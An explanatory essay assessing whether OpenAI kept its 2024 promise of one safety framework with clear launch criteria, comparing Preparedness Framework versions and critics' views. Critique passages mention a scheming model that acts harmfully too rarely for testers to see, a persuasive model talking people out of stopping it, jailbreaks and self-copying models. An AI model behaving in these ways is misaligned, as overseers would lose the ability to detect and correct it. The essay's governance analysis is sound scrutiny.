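# OpenAI's 2024 promise of one safety framework with clear launch criteria, and whether it was kept

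## What OpenAI promised in September 2024

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, writes its own rules for deciding when a new model is safe enough to release, as do some other developers of advanced AI. On 16 September 2024 it announced that it was adopting the recommendations of its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). One was a plan, described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), for an "integrated safety and security framework with clearly defined success criteria for model launches". Seven months later the company published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding on safeguards. Version 2 is the closest OpenAI has come to delivering the promised framework. Judging how well it matches the promise requires some interpretation, because the whole recommendation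 is only five sentences long.

### The committee and its review

The board set up the SSC at the end of May 2024. As TIME reported, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI that month. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control if they surpassed human intelligence. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and the team broke up after the two men left. Six months earlier, the board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, then quickly reinstated him when employees and investors revolted.

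Altman nonetheless got a seat on the new committee. OpenAI's announcement of 28 May 2024 named four directors to lead it: Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Altman and Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to make machine-learning systems robust, joined in August; OpenAI's notice of his appointment (2024) still lists Altman as a member. At this stage the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's processes and safeguards, after which the company would tell the public which recommendations it had adopted.

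That public account, the September announcement, covers five areas: independent governance, security measures, transparency, work with external organisations, and unifying OpenAI's safety frameworks. Most of the press coverage was about the governance change. The SSC became what OpenAI called an independent board oversight committee, chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the in-house experts left the committee, according to TIME. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, would oversee launches and could delay one until OpenAI had addressed the safety concerns.

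All four members of the committee were OpenAI directors, so it was independent of the company's management but still part of its board. heise online, in *OpenAI founds independent body*, called it "(almost) independent", which seems about right. In a May 2024 *Economist* article quoted by TIME, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left the board after Altman's return, argued that self-regulation of this kind would "end up unenforceable" without external oversight. Their objection applies to the September promise as a whole, since the announcement gave no outside body a role in enforcing it.

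### The launch rule OpenAI already had

OpenAI had already been working under a safety framework since December 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals with catastrophic risk, defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and improve itself without much human help.

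In each category, OpenAI gave a model two grades, each Low, Medium, High or Critical. The pre-mitigation score described the model without safeguards, tuned and prompted to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. The post-mitigation score described the same model with safeguards in place, such as training it to refuse certain requests. The launch rule was that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." Another rule let OpenAI continue developing a model only if its post-mitigation score was High or below.

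| Level | What the model can do (CBRN) | What OpenAI may do at this post-mitigation score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offers about as much help as a textbook or search engine | Release it and develop it further |
| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Release it and develop it further |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat | Develop it further, but not release it |
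| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Neither, apart from work that makes it safer |

This launch criterion is clear, since a model's score determined whether it could be launched, but the way a model got its score was less definite. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative", and the sample scorecard in the document has "X%" where test results would go. The company also noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a mitigation, so a model with High capabilities could still reach some users.

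OpenAI followed this procedure for o1-preview, which it released four days before the September announcement. The o1 system card of 12 September 2024 (a system card is OpenAI's report on a model's safety tests) describes "indicators", tests whose results point to a possible risk level. For cybersecurity, testers gave a near-final version of o1-preview a set of hacking puzzles, with 12 attempts at each. It solved 26.7% of those at high-school level, none at collegiate level and 2.5% at professional level. The final version solved 43.0%, none and 7.3%. OpenAI judged that neither version's results amounted to Medium risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews such evidence and has members from across the company, rated the model Low for cybersecurity and autonomy and Medium for persuasion and CBRN. To err on the side of caution, it gave the same ratings with safeguards in place. The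 model's overall score was therefore Medium, the highest the rule permitted for release.

Under the 2023 framework, the SAG made recommendations, but OpenAI Leadership, meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, made the final decision on a launch. The board could reverse that decision. Leadership could also act without the SAG's participation. Changes to the framework itself went from the SAG to Leadership for a decision, which the board could also reverse.

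If a model reached High before mitigations, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company also promised to harden its security so that nobody could steal the model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI described the framework as only one part of its approach to safety, alongside separate work on bias, false statements and ordinary misuse.

### The promise in six parts

In the fifth recommendation, OpenAI said that safety and security involve many teams and that the work has become more complex as the company has grown. It then made a few commitments, each of which can be checked separately.

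1. OpenAI would have one integrated framework for safety and security, covering model development and monitoring. It titled the recommendation "Unifying our safety frameworks", in the plural, so it evidently thought it had more than one. To meet this part, a single set of rules should govern how the company tests a model, how it protects the model from theft and how it watches the model after release.

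2. The framework would contain clearly defined success criteria for launches. On a plain reading, somebody should be able to state before a launch what the model has to achieve, and to tell afterwards whether it did. OpenAI did not promise numerical thresholds. The 2023 rule is the obvious yardstick, and criteria that leave more room for judgement than "medium or below" would be hard to present as an advance in clarity.

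3. OpenAI would base the framework on risk assessments. This is the easiest part to satisfy, because the 2023 framework already worked that way.

4. The SSC would approve the framework. Here the promise departs most from earlier practice, in which OpenAI Leadership decided on changes to the framework and the board could step in afterwards. Outsiders can confirm the approval only if OpenAI or the committee discloses it.

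5. The framework would adapt as models became more capable. OpenAI gave the purpose, which was to manage "increased complexity and risks", but no schedule and no direction. Taken literally, a revision that loosened a safeguard would count as adaptation just as much as one that tightened it. The stated purpose makes it fairer to ask whether the safeguards kept pace with the risks.

6. OpenAI would reorganise its teams to carry the plan out. The company put this in the past tense: it had already "reorganized research, safety, and policy teams". It did not name the teams or the people in charge of them. What remains to check is whether the arrangement lasted, which came up again in a later dispute over the preparedness team.

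The second part of the promise may have meant writing new criteria, or it may have meant gathering existing ones into one place and stating them clearly. Even the second, less ambitious reading requires that the criteria be clear. Some launch criteria that covered security already existed by September 2024, because OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that the SSC had reviewed the "safety and security criteria" used to judge o1 fit for launch. The announcement does not list them. OpenAI also described itself as "building upon" its existing launch processes.

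The omissions matter at least as much for judging whether OpenAI kept its word. The company set no deadline, so it could never strictly be late. It did not name the document that would result, so outsiders have to work out which later policy counts as the integrated framework. It also did not promise to publish the framework, so in principle it could have kept all six parts of the promise in private. In the section on transparency, OpenAI said only that it would look for more ways to share and explain its safety work.

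An earlier pledge partly fills the last of these gaps. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI and other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In its safety update of 21 May 2024, OpenAI described one of these as a pledge to "publish safety frameworks like the Preparedness Framework". If the integrated framework was to be of that kind, OpenAI had already agreed to publish it. OpenAI also restated the 2023 launch rule in the update, so it was still presenting that rule to governments a week before it created the SSC.

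Some of the press coverage made the promise sound stronger than it was. McKay, in *OpenAI Updates Safety and Security Measures with Independent Oversight*, described a framework "with risk assessments approved by the SSC". In OpenAI's text, the committee approves the framework, which is based on risk assessments. Approving the assessments themselves would require the committee to sign off on the evidence for each new model, but it might approve a framework once and then leave management to apply it. Under the announcement, the SSC's role in individual launches is to receive briefings, exercise oversight and, if necessary, order a delay. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, also overstated this role, writing that the committee could "supervise" safety evaluations. OpenAI never promised that the SSC would approve each model's risk assessment, so it shouldn't be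 faulted for the lack of such approvals.

### From the announcement to April 2025

The 2023 rule continued to govern launches for some months. When OpenAI released the full version of o1, it printed the rule at the top of the o1 system card of 5 December 2024, and the SAG again rated the model Medium overall. The rule appears again in the o3-mini system card of 31 January 2025. o3-mini, a smaller model, was the first to reach Medium for autonomy, because of its improved coding and research engineering. It still did poorly on tests of the real-world machine-learning research that a High rating would require. Both launches stayed within the 2023 limit, so OpenAI did not have to hold either model back or lower its score.

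In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit in Paris, OpenAI said it was working on a new version of the Preparedness Framework and planned to publish it "later this year". It expected to refine its risk thresholds and mitigation strategies, drawing on a year of testing and expert feedback. It also restated the 2023 limits on deployment and development, now prefaced by "currently", and repeated that the SSC could delay a release.

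The February update links to the September announcement but never mentions an integrated framework or success criteria for launches. OpenAI presented the coming revision of the Preparedness Framework as the next edition of an existing policy. The update also covers safety and security largely separately. The Preparedness Framework comes under "Managing Frontier Risk", while most of the material on protecting models and research infrastructure is in a later chapter on best practices, alongside red-teaming and the labelling of AI-generated images. This is weak evidence of what was happening inside OpenAI, since a progress report for a summit need not cover every internal project. But the February wording doesn't identify the revised Preparedness Framework as the promised integrated framework, so anyone who treats it as such is drawing an inference.

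OpenAI published the revised framework, version 2, in April 2025. It released its next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, the same month, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says they were the first launch under version 2. From then on, the "medium or below" rule no longer decided what OpenAI could release.

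## How a launch is decided under the April 2025 framework

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that version 2 carries out the September 2024 recommendation. In the document, OpenAI gives four reasons for the update: stronger models will need safeguards that take more planning, more frequent releases call for tests that can run automatically, a growing number of companies are building frontier models and can learn from one another, and OpenAI has another year of experience. Neither these reasons nor the document's list of twelve changes includes the recommendation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the release, mentions neither the recommendation nor the SSC. The "clear criteria" OpenAI advertises in the post are for choosing which capabilities to track, not for launching a model.

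The link between the promise and version 2 is therefore still an inference, though a fairly safe one. Version 2 covers the security of models as well as their misuse, as an integrated framework would have to, and OpenAI's call for more "planning and coordination across the company" resembles the language of the September announcement. No later document fits the promise better. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 2 was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. A rewrite was under way by then, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

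### Deciding what the model can do

Suppose OpenAI has trained a new frontier model that is unusually good at biology and wants to put it into ChatGPT. OpenAI first has to decide whether the framework covers it. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) even if only OpenAI staff use them, and big changes to how people can use an existing model. The SAG decides doubtful cases. The framework clearly covers the biology model, since it is a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release.

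A model reaches the relevant threshold, High in the biological and chemical category, if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The help must exceed what a person could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI therefore can't argue at this stage that a model adds nothing because rival chatbots already offer the same help.

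This threshold is narrower in one respect than the 2023 version of High, which a model could also reach by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. Under version 2, that ability is enough by itself to meet a threshold only if the threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then rated Critical.

OpenAI then runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, to find out how much help a determined attacker could get. The biological tests cover the stages from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and also check how well the model works with outside tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

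Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. These thresholds are the closest thing in version 2 to numerical launch criteria, but OpenAI doesn't publish them in the framework. Staff put the test results, along with anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. The thresholds alone don't determine the SAG's finding, which also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

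The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. It may stop there if the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, but the framework does not require it to find that the model has reached High capability if they go above.

This discretion can also favour caution, as it did with ChatGPT agent, a system that does research on the web, operates a browser and runs code. OpenAI released it in July 2025 alongside the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and treated the launch as High in the biological and chemical category, the first time it had done so. OpenAI admitted that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. It later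 treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, in the same way. A rule that required proof that a model had crossed the threshold would have let both launch without the High safeguards. But an outsider who knew the threshold and all the test scores still could not have predicted OpenAI's finding with confidence.

### Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough

Once OpenAI treats the model as High in biology, it must also apply security controls against theft while the model is still in development and have safeguards against misuse in place before release.

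For security, OpenAI says it will require multi-factor authentication, access limited to what each job needs, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock incident response and regular third-party audits. An auditor could check most of these, but OpenAI does not specify how strong an attacker the controls must stop.

The safeguards against misuse are much more open. OpenAI identifies the plausible ways in which the model could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure them and how well they must perform. It can then rest its case on one or more of three claims:

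- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its training).
- **Usage monitoring:** people or automated systems would catch a malicious user before the harm reached an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who can use the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

Evidence for these claims might include how often hired testers break through, how quickly OpenAI fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, or whether a banned user can open new accounts. OpenAI gives no pass mark for any of them and says its examples should not be taken as "a definitive checklist". Two models with the same biological capability could therefore be released with quite different safeguards and both comply. This flexibility is defensible because many of the techniques still need research, as OpenAI acknowledges, and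 a fixed list might lock in safeguards that soon stop working. But it also means that OpenAI sets the pass marks internally, separately for each launch.

The results go into the Safeguards Report, which covers the routes to harm, the safeguards for each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations in the evidence. OpenAI can reuse safeguards, and it expects most launches may need few new ones.

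The SAG considers this report alongside the Capabilities Report. It also takes account of the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then do one of three things:

1. Find that it is confident the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and recommend deployment.
2. Ask for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
3. Find that the safeguards fall short, and recommend better ones or a different kind of release.

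The decision now depends almost entirely on what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company sets no numerical limit on how likely such harm may be. If the SAG thought that releasing the biology model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack on that scale, it could not tell from the framework whether that was low enough. Any such estimate would be very rough, so a numerical limit might give a false impression of precision. But without any limit, two careful people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the model had passed.

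The SAG's recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which makes the decision. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying, plus information about safeguards if the model is beyond a High threshold. It can redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish the two reports themselves, though employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI followed the steps and gave reasons, but they will often have to trust OpenAI about how strong the evidence is.

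### What replaced "medium or below"

Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability. The 2023 rule's limit of "medium or below" applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model that scored High without them if they brought its score down to Medium. The larger change is in how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards have worked.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
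|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High and Critical | High and Critical |
| How OpenAI assesses safeguards | It repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model | It assesses each safeguard and how well it works |
| Condition for release | A post-mitigation score of Medium or below | Capability below High, or safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Final decision | OpenAI Leadership | OpenAI Leadership |

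In the list of changes, OpenAI calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and says it is moving to a more thorough assessment. It does not spell out the flaw there, but one problem is that a model that refuses every test question will get a low score, which mostly shows how it responds to those questions in that wording. The 2023 rules asked testers to look for the worst known case, but a determined attacker may find a worse one after release. Some of the most useful safeguards also work outside the model. Banning an abusive user or limiting access to vetted scientists makes the biology model safer without changing its test answers.

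OpenAI seems to be right that examining each safeguard directly should give a better picture of the risk than repeating the capability tests. The drawback is that version 2 has no separate grade for a safeguarded model, which removes a fixed limit on release. Under the old method, assigning that grade took plenty of judgement, as the ratings for o1 showed, but a model the SAG rated High after mitigations could not be released. Now, when the SAG finds that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it has in effect already recommended the launch.

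OpenAI's explanation for dropping the lower levels is less convincing. It says that "low" and "medium" were "not operationally involved" in its preparedness work, although its launch rule had used "medium" for more than a year. The charitable reading is that only the threshold between Medium and High ever mattered, and version 2 does keep a threshold at High. But version 2 no longer defines a level that safeguards must bring a model's risk down to.

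### Who decides

As in 2023, the SAG advises and Leadership (the CEO or a delegate) makes the final decision, with or without the SAG's participation. Leadership is also responsible for accepting any remaining risk. It appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. In 2023 OpenAI had said Leadership would consult the board on these appointments, but version 2 leaves that out. The people who judge whether the biology model's safeguards are good enough therefore serve at the discretion of the person who may want to release it.

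The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) then gets "visibility into processes", and can review decisions and require reports from Leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. Most of this wording comes from the 2023 framework, which gave all of these powers to the board. The April 2025 version gives the reviewing role to the SSC but leaves the power to reverse a decision with the board. It also drops a line saying the board would receive the appropriate documents without having to ask.

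On paper, this gives the SSC a smaller role than OpenAI announced in September 2024. Version 2 doesn't mention the briefings on major releases or the power to delay a launch that OpenAI described then. OpenAI may well have continued both, but no step in the April 2025 procedure requires the committee's consent for the biology model.

There is no such step for the framework itself either. As in 2023, the SAG makes a recommendation on proposed changes and Leadership decides. OpenAI does not say in version 2 or the accompanying blog post that the SSC approved the new text. The committee could have approved it without a public announcement, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether OpenAI kept this part of the promise.

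### The October 2025 commitments

The committee's powers became clearer, and apparently stronger, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the OpenAI nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) deals with the SSC in some detail:

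- The SSC stays with the nonprofit. Its chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but may attend all of the PBC's board and committee meetings as an observer.
- The nonprofit and the PBC will sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release.
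- When they deal with safety and security, SSC members and PBC directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains closely matching commitments, including the power to halt a release.

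It is hard to say how much of this was new. Under the California memorandum, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release, and its approval right is "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. The memorandum traces the committee's authority to a written decision of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the promise. If the SSC already had an effective approval right in April 2025, it may have used it on version 2, but the memorandum does not mention the framework's approval. The agreement clearly added some outside accountability, because the committee's powers are now part of a signed agreement with a state official, and disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco.

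For the biology model, passing the framework's tests therefore no longer guarantees a release, if it ever did. The SAG could find the safeguards sufficient, Leadership could approve the launch, and the SSC could still stop it. This is a sensible protection against thresholds that turn out to be wrong, but it also adds a decision for which OpenAI has published no criteria, except that the committee must consider only the mission.

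The SSC does seem to use its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, although according to the review, OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened. By September 2026, OpenAI had not published the board decision that defines the SSC's authority or added the power to halt a release to the Preparedness Framework.

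## What outside critics said about the 2025 framework

Experts disagreed about version 2 from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that some commended OpenAI for publishing it, citing its clearer risk categories and its attention to threats such as models that copy themselves. Others thought the company was backing away from earlier commitments.

None of the main critics seems to have compared the framework with the September 2024 promise. Two writers compared it closely with the 2023 version, a group of academics analysed its wording, and two organisations graded it alongside other companies' policies. Much of what they found is still relevant to the promise, especially to whether the launch criteria are clear. But some of their complaints are that OpenAI weakened something it had said in 2023, which would not in itself break the 2024 promise.

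### A launch standard with no pass mark

Under version 2, OpenAI can release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zack Stein-Perlman (2025) objects that this doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards will hold. He argues that the wording "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous model. He finds the High threshold for biology similarly unclear, because a model reaches it by enabling novices to create a known threat, which could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them.

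Stein-Perlman thinks version 2 has a more sensible structure than the 2023 framework and explains more clearly how capability tests and safeguards fit together. He also welcomes its coverage of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in models that only OpenAI's staff use. The 2023 framework had one sentence on the subject. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale.

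Even here, he thinks the standard is too loose. OpenAI lists five arguments it could make for each way a misaligned model might cause severe harm:

- The model can't carry out tasks on its own.
- It has good values.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- Human or AI overseers would catch it.
- It lacks the access it would need.

One of these can be enough. The evidence that a model has good values might be that testers failed to provoke bad behaviour and that earlier models caused no serious trouble. Stein-Perlman objects that a scheming model could take harmful actions so rarely that testers would never see one.

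In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) is more worried about who applies the standard. He reads version 2 as a request for trust because OpenAI Leadership can overrule the SAG and change the framework, though he credits OpenAI with being open about this. He would prefer several bodies to have a veto over releases. Stein-Perlman doesn't expect the SAG, the SSC or the board to succeed if they object to a launch. Kolter testified that the company did not push back on the SSC's requests for delay, which counts against that prediction, at least for the SSC.

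Mowshowitz also argues for keeping the Low and Medium levels. He concedes that they did little to restrict launches, since any model OpenAI would build was at least Low and everyone agreed that it could release a Medium one. But the four levels gave outsiders a scale for comparing models and for asking how dangerous Medium was. o3-mini's Medium rating for autonomy supports his argument, since readers could see from it that something had changed while the model was still far from High. Under version 2, a model far below High and one just short of it get the same finding, so readers have to work out from the published test results how close a model is to High.

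In OpenAI's defence, its competitors are no more precise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the policies of twelve companies for the research organisation SaferAI. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI got the highest score for describing in words what those safeguards should achieve, for its three claims about robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. The immature science is a fair excuse for leaving out numbers, but OpenAI had promised clear criteria and could have described the required level of confidence in words.

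### Commitments dropped or loosened

The most noticeable removal was persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked in 2023. In version 2 it is neither a Tracked Category nor one of the new Research Categories, which are for risks OpenAI wants to study further before tracking them fully.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It says persuasion does not meet these criteria. It plans to address persuasion risks by limiting political uses of its products, investigating influence operations, and relying on wider measures such as laws on labelling AI-generated content.

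Mowshowitz replies that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, which would make the harm irremediable in practice. Stein-Perlman thinks OpenAI was right to remove the category, though he is somewhat concerned about manipulation and deception. OpenAI's reasoning works better for ordinary propaganda than for the extreme case that worries Mowshowitz. A Research Category would have suited that case well, since OpenAI created those categories for risks that don't yet meet its tests. The framework no longer commits OpenAI to testing persuasion before a launch or publishing the results.

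OpenAI also moved two parts of the old autonomy category into the Research Categories: acting independently over long periods, and surviving and replicating without human help. It said its accounts of how these could lead to severe harm were not mature enough for full tracking. Mowshowitz objects that needing more research doesn't make a risk smaller, though he accepts the similar move for nuclear and radiological threats.

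The critics disagree about another omission. The 2023 framework had a workstream for finding new kinds of risk, but the 2025 framework has only periodic reviews of the categories. Mowshowitz valued the workstream because it didn't depend on someone identifying the danger first. Stein-Perlman is glad it is gone because he thinks it never made sense and OpenAI ignored it.

According to Fortune, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models (finished models trained further on additional examples). He added that he was happy overall to see the update. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Version 2 tells testers to match their methods to the access attackers are likely to have, and gives fine-tuning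 as an example for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI will release.

OpenAI has narrowed this commitment without removing it. For example, letting customers fine-tune an existing model can still trigger new tests under the framework. The narrower approach makes some sense because people who can only chat with a model can't retrain it. But someone who stole the weights could, and OpenAI's own security rules treat theft as a serious possibility, so tests limited to what ordinary users can do would understate the danger.

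The 2023 framework said qualified third parties would audit OpenAI's risk scores and the safeguards behind them. Under the 2025 framework, outsiders evaluate a model or stress-test its safeguards only if OpenAI decides that the launch warrants it and suitable testing is available. Regular outside audits remain only for security controls. OpenAI gives no reason for the change. Stein-Perlman calls the new wording "weaker but more honest", because in his view OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

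OpenAI's practice looks somewhat better than its framework's wording. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine AI companies. The index lists strong external testing among OpenAI's achievements. It also found that OpenAI's outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and that almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

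OpenAI says it is giving safety drills lower priority in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards, which it considers more durable. Those attempts show whether a safeguard works, but they don't really replace drills, which show whether people know what to do when it fails. Version 2 keeps an emergency procedure for getting a rapid decision from the SAG, but OpenAI no longer prioritises rehearsing that kind of response.

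Adler's word "quietly" fits some of these changes. OpenAI's list of changes includes persuasion and the drills but omits the narrower fine-tuning tests and the loss of mandatory audits. Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on the list.

OpenAI rejected the broader accusation that it was cutting corners. In April 2025, a spokesperson responded to a *Financial Times* report that the company had reduced testing time from months to days. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the spokesperson cited the updated framework and said OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". But version 2 of the framework sets no minimum testing time, so citing it can't settle that dispute.

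### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Version 2 also allows for the possibility that another company will develop or release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in the same capability area, on three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
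2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

If a rival released a model that would help anyone make a known biological weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would prevent less harm than before, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. The safeguards would still hinder legitimate users, such as scientists whose questions the model wrongly refuses.

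Stein-Perlman defends the clause. He doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he would rather have a public promise to do so than none. He also thinks the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards are ever inadequate. Mowshowitz is sympathetic too, but points out that two companies could each call the other reckless. He wants OpenAI to name the rival, and suggests that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's protections clearly go further than the rival's.

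The main objection is that such clauses could produce a race to the bottom. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure their risk against one another, one company's weaker standards lower the baseline for the rest. They found similar provisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute reports the same worry among its reviewers. OpenAI's third condition slows this process but doesn't stop it, because it only requires OpenAI to do better than the developer that lowered its standards. The first condition offers more protection, but OpenAI decides whether that condition has been met.

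The conditions attached to the clause make it more defensible than an unconditional right to copy a careless competitor. But the clause also makes the launch criteria less predictable, since the safeguards a model needs can depend on what another company has done. OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders should at least find out about it.

### Judging the framework by its wording

The harshest criticism came in September 2025 from Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies how objects make some actions easier and others harder. In the theory's terms, a road sign "requests" that drivers slow down, while a locked gate "refuses" to let them through. They assessed whether the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action.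 Only demands and refusals count as impossible to work around.

They coded what version 2 has to say to OpenAI Leadership, the SAG and the SSC. They also compared its coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories. They reached three main findings:

- The framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none.
- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with Medium capabilities for severe harm.
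- It allows the CEO to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The researchers found that version 2 calls for some evaluation in three of the catalogue's 24 risk categories and some research in three more. But the catalogue includes discrimination, environmental harm and job quality, which a policy on catastrophic risk would not normally cover. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini for bias, hallucinations and other problems outside the framework. The low count therefore shows that version 2 has a narrow scope, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI neglects the other risks.

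The claim that version 2 demands nothing depends on how the researchers treat enforcement. OpenAI uses firm language in places, writing that models with High capability "must have" adequate safeguards before release. The researchers still find no demands, partly because Leadership can bypass the process and partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The first reason is a real criticism of OpenAI's rules, but the second would apply to any voluntary policy, however strict, so it can't help readers tell a good one from a bad one.

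Outside enforcement has also become a little stronger. Stelling and colleagues describe a California law under which a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for that law, so it is uncertain how far the fines would apply to breaches of version 2.

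Coggins and colleagues' weakest finding is that version 2 encourages OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities. They infer this mainly from OpenAI's decision to drop the terms "low" and "medium". But the 2023 rule already let OpenAI release Medium models, as it did with o1.

Their third finding holds up best, because OpenAI explicitly says that Leadership can act without the SAG. The clearest refusal in their coding is that the SAG cannot block Leadership's decisions. However, the researchers support the finding partly with an incorrect claim that OpenAI's CEO co-leads the SSC. They cite the May 2024 announcement, but Altman left the committee that September, so they understate its independence from management.

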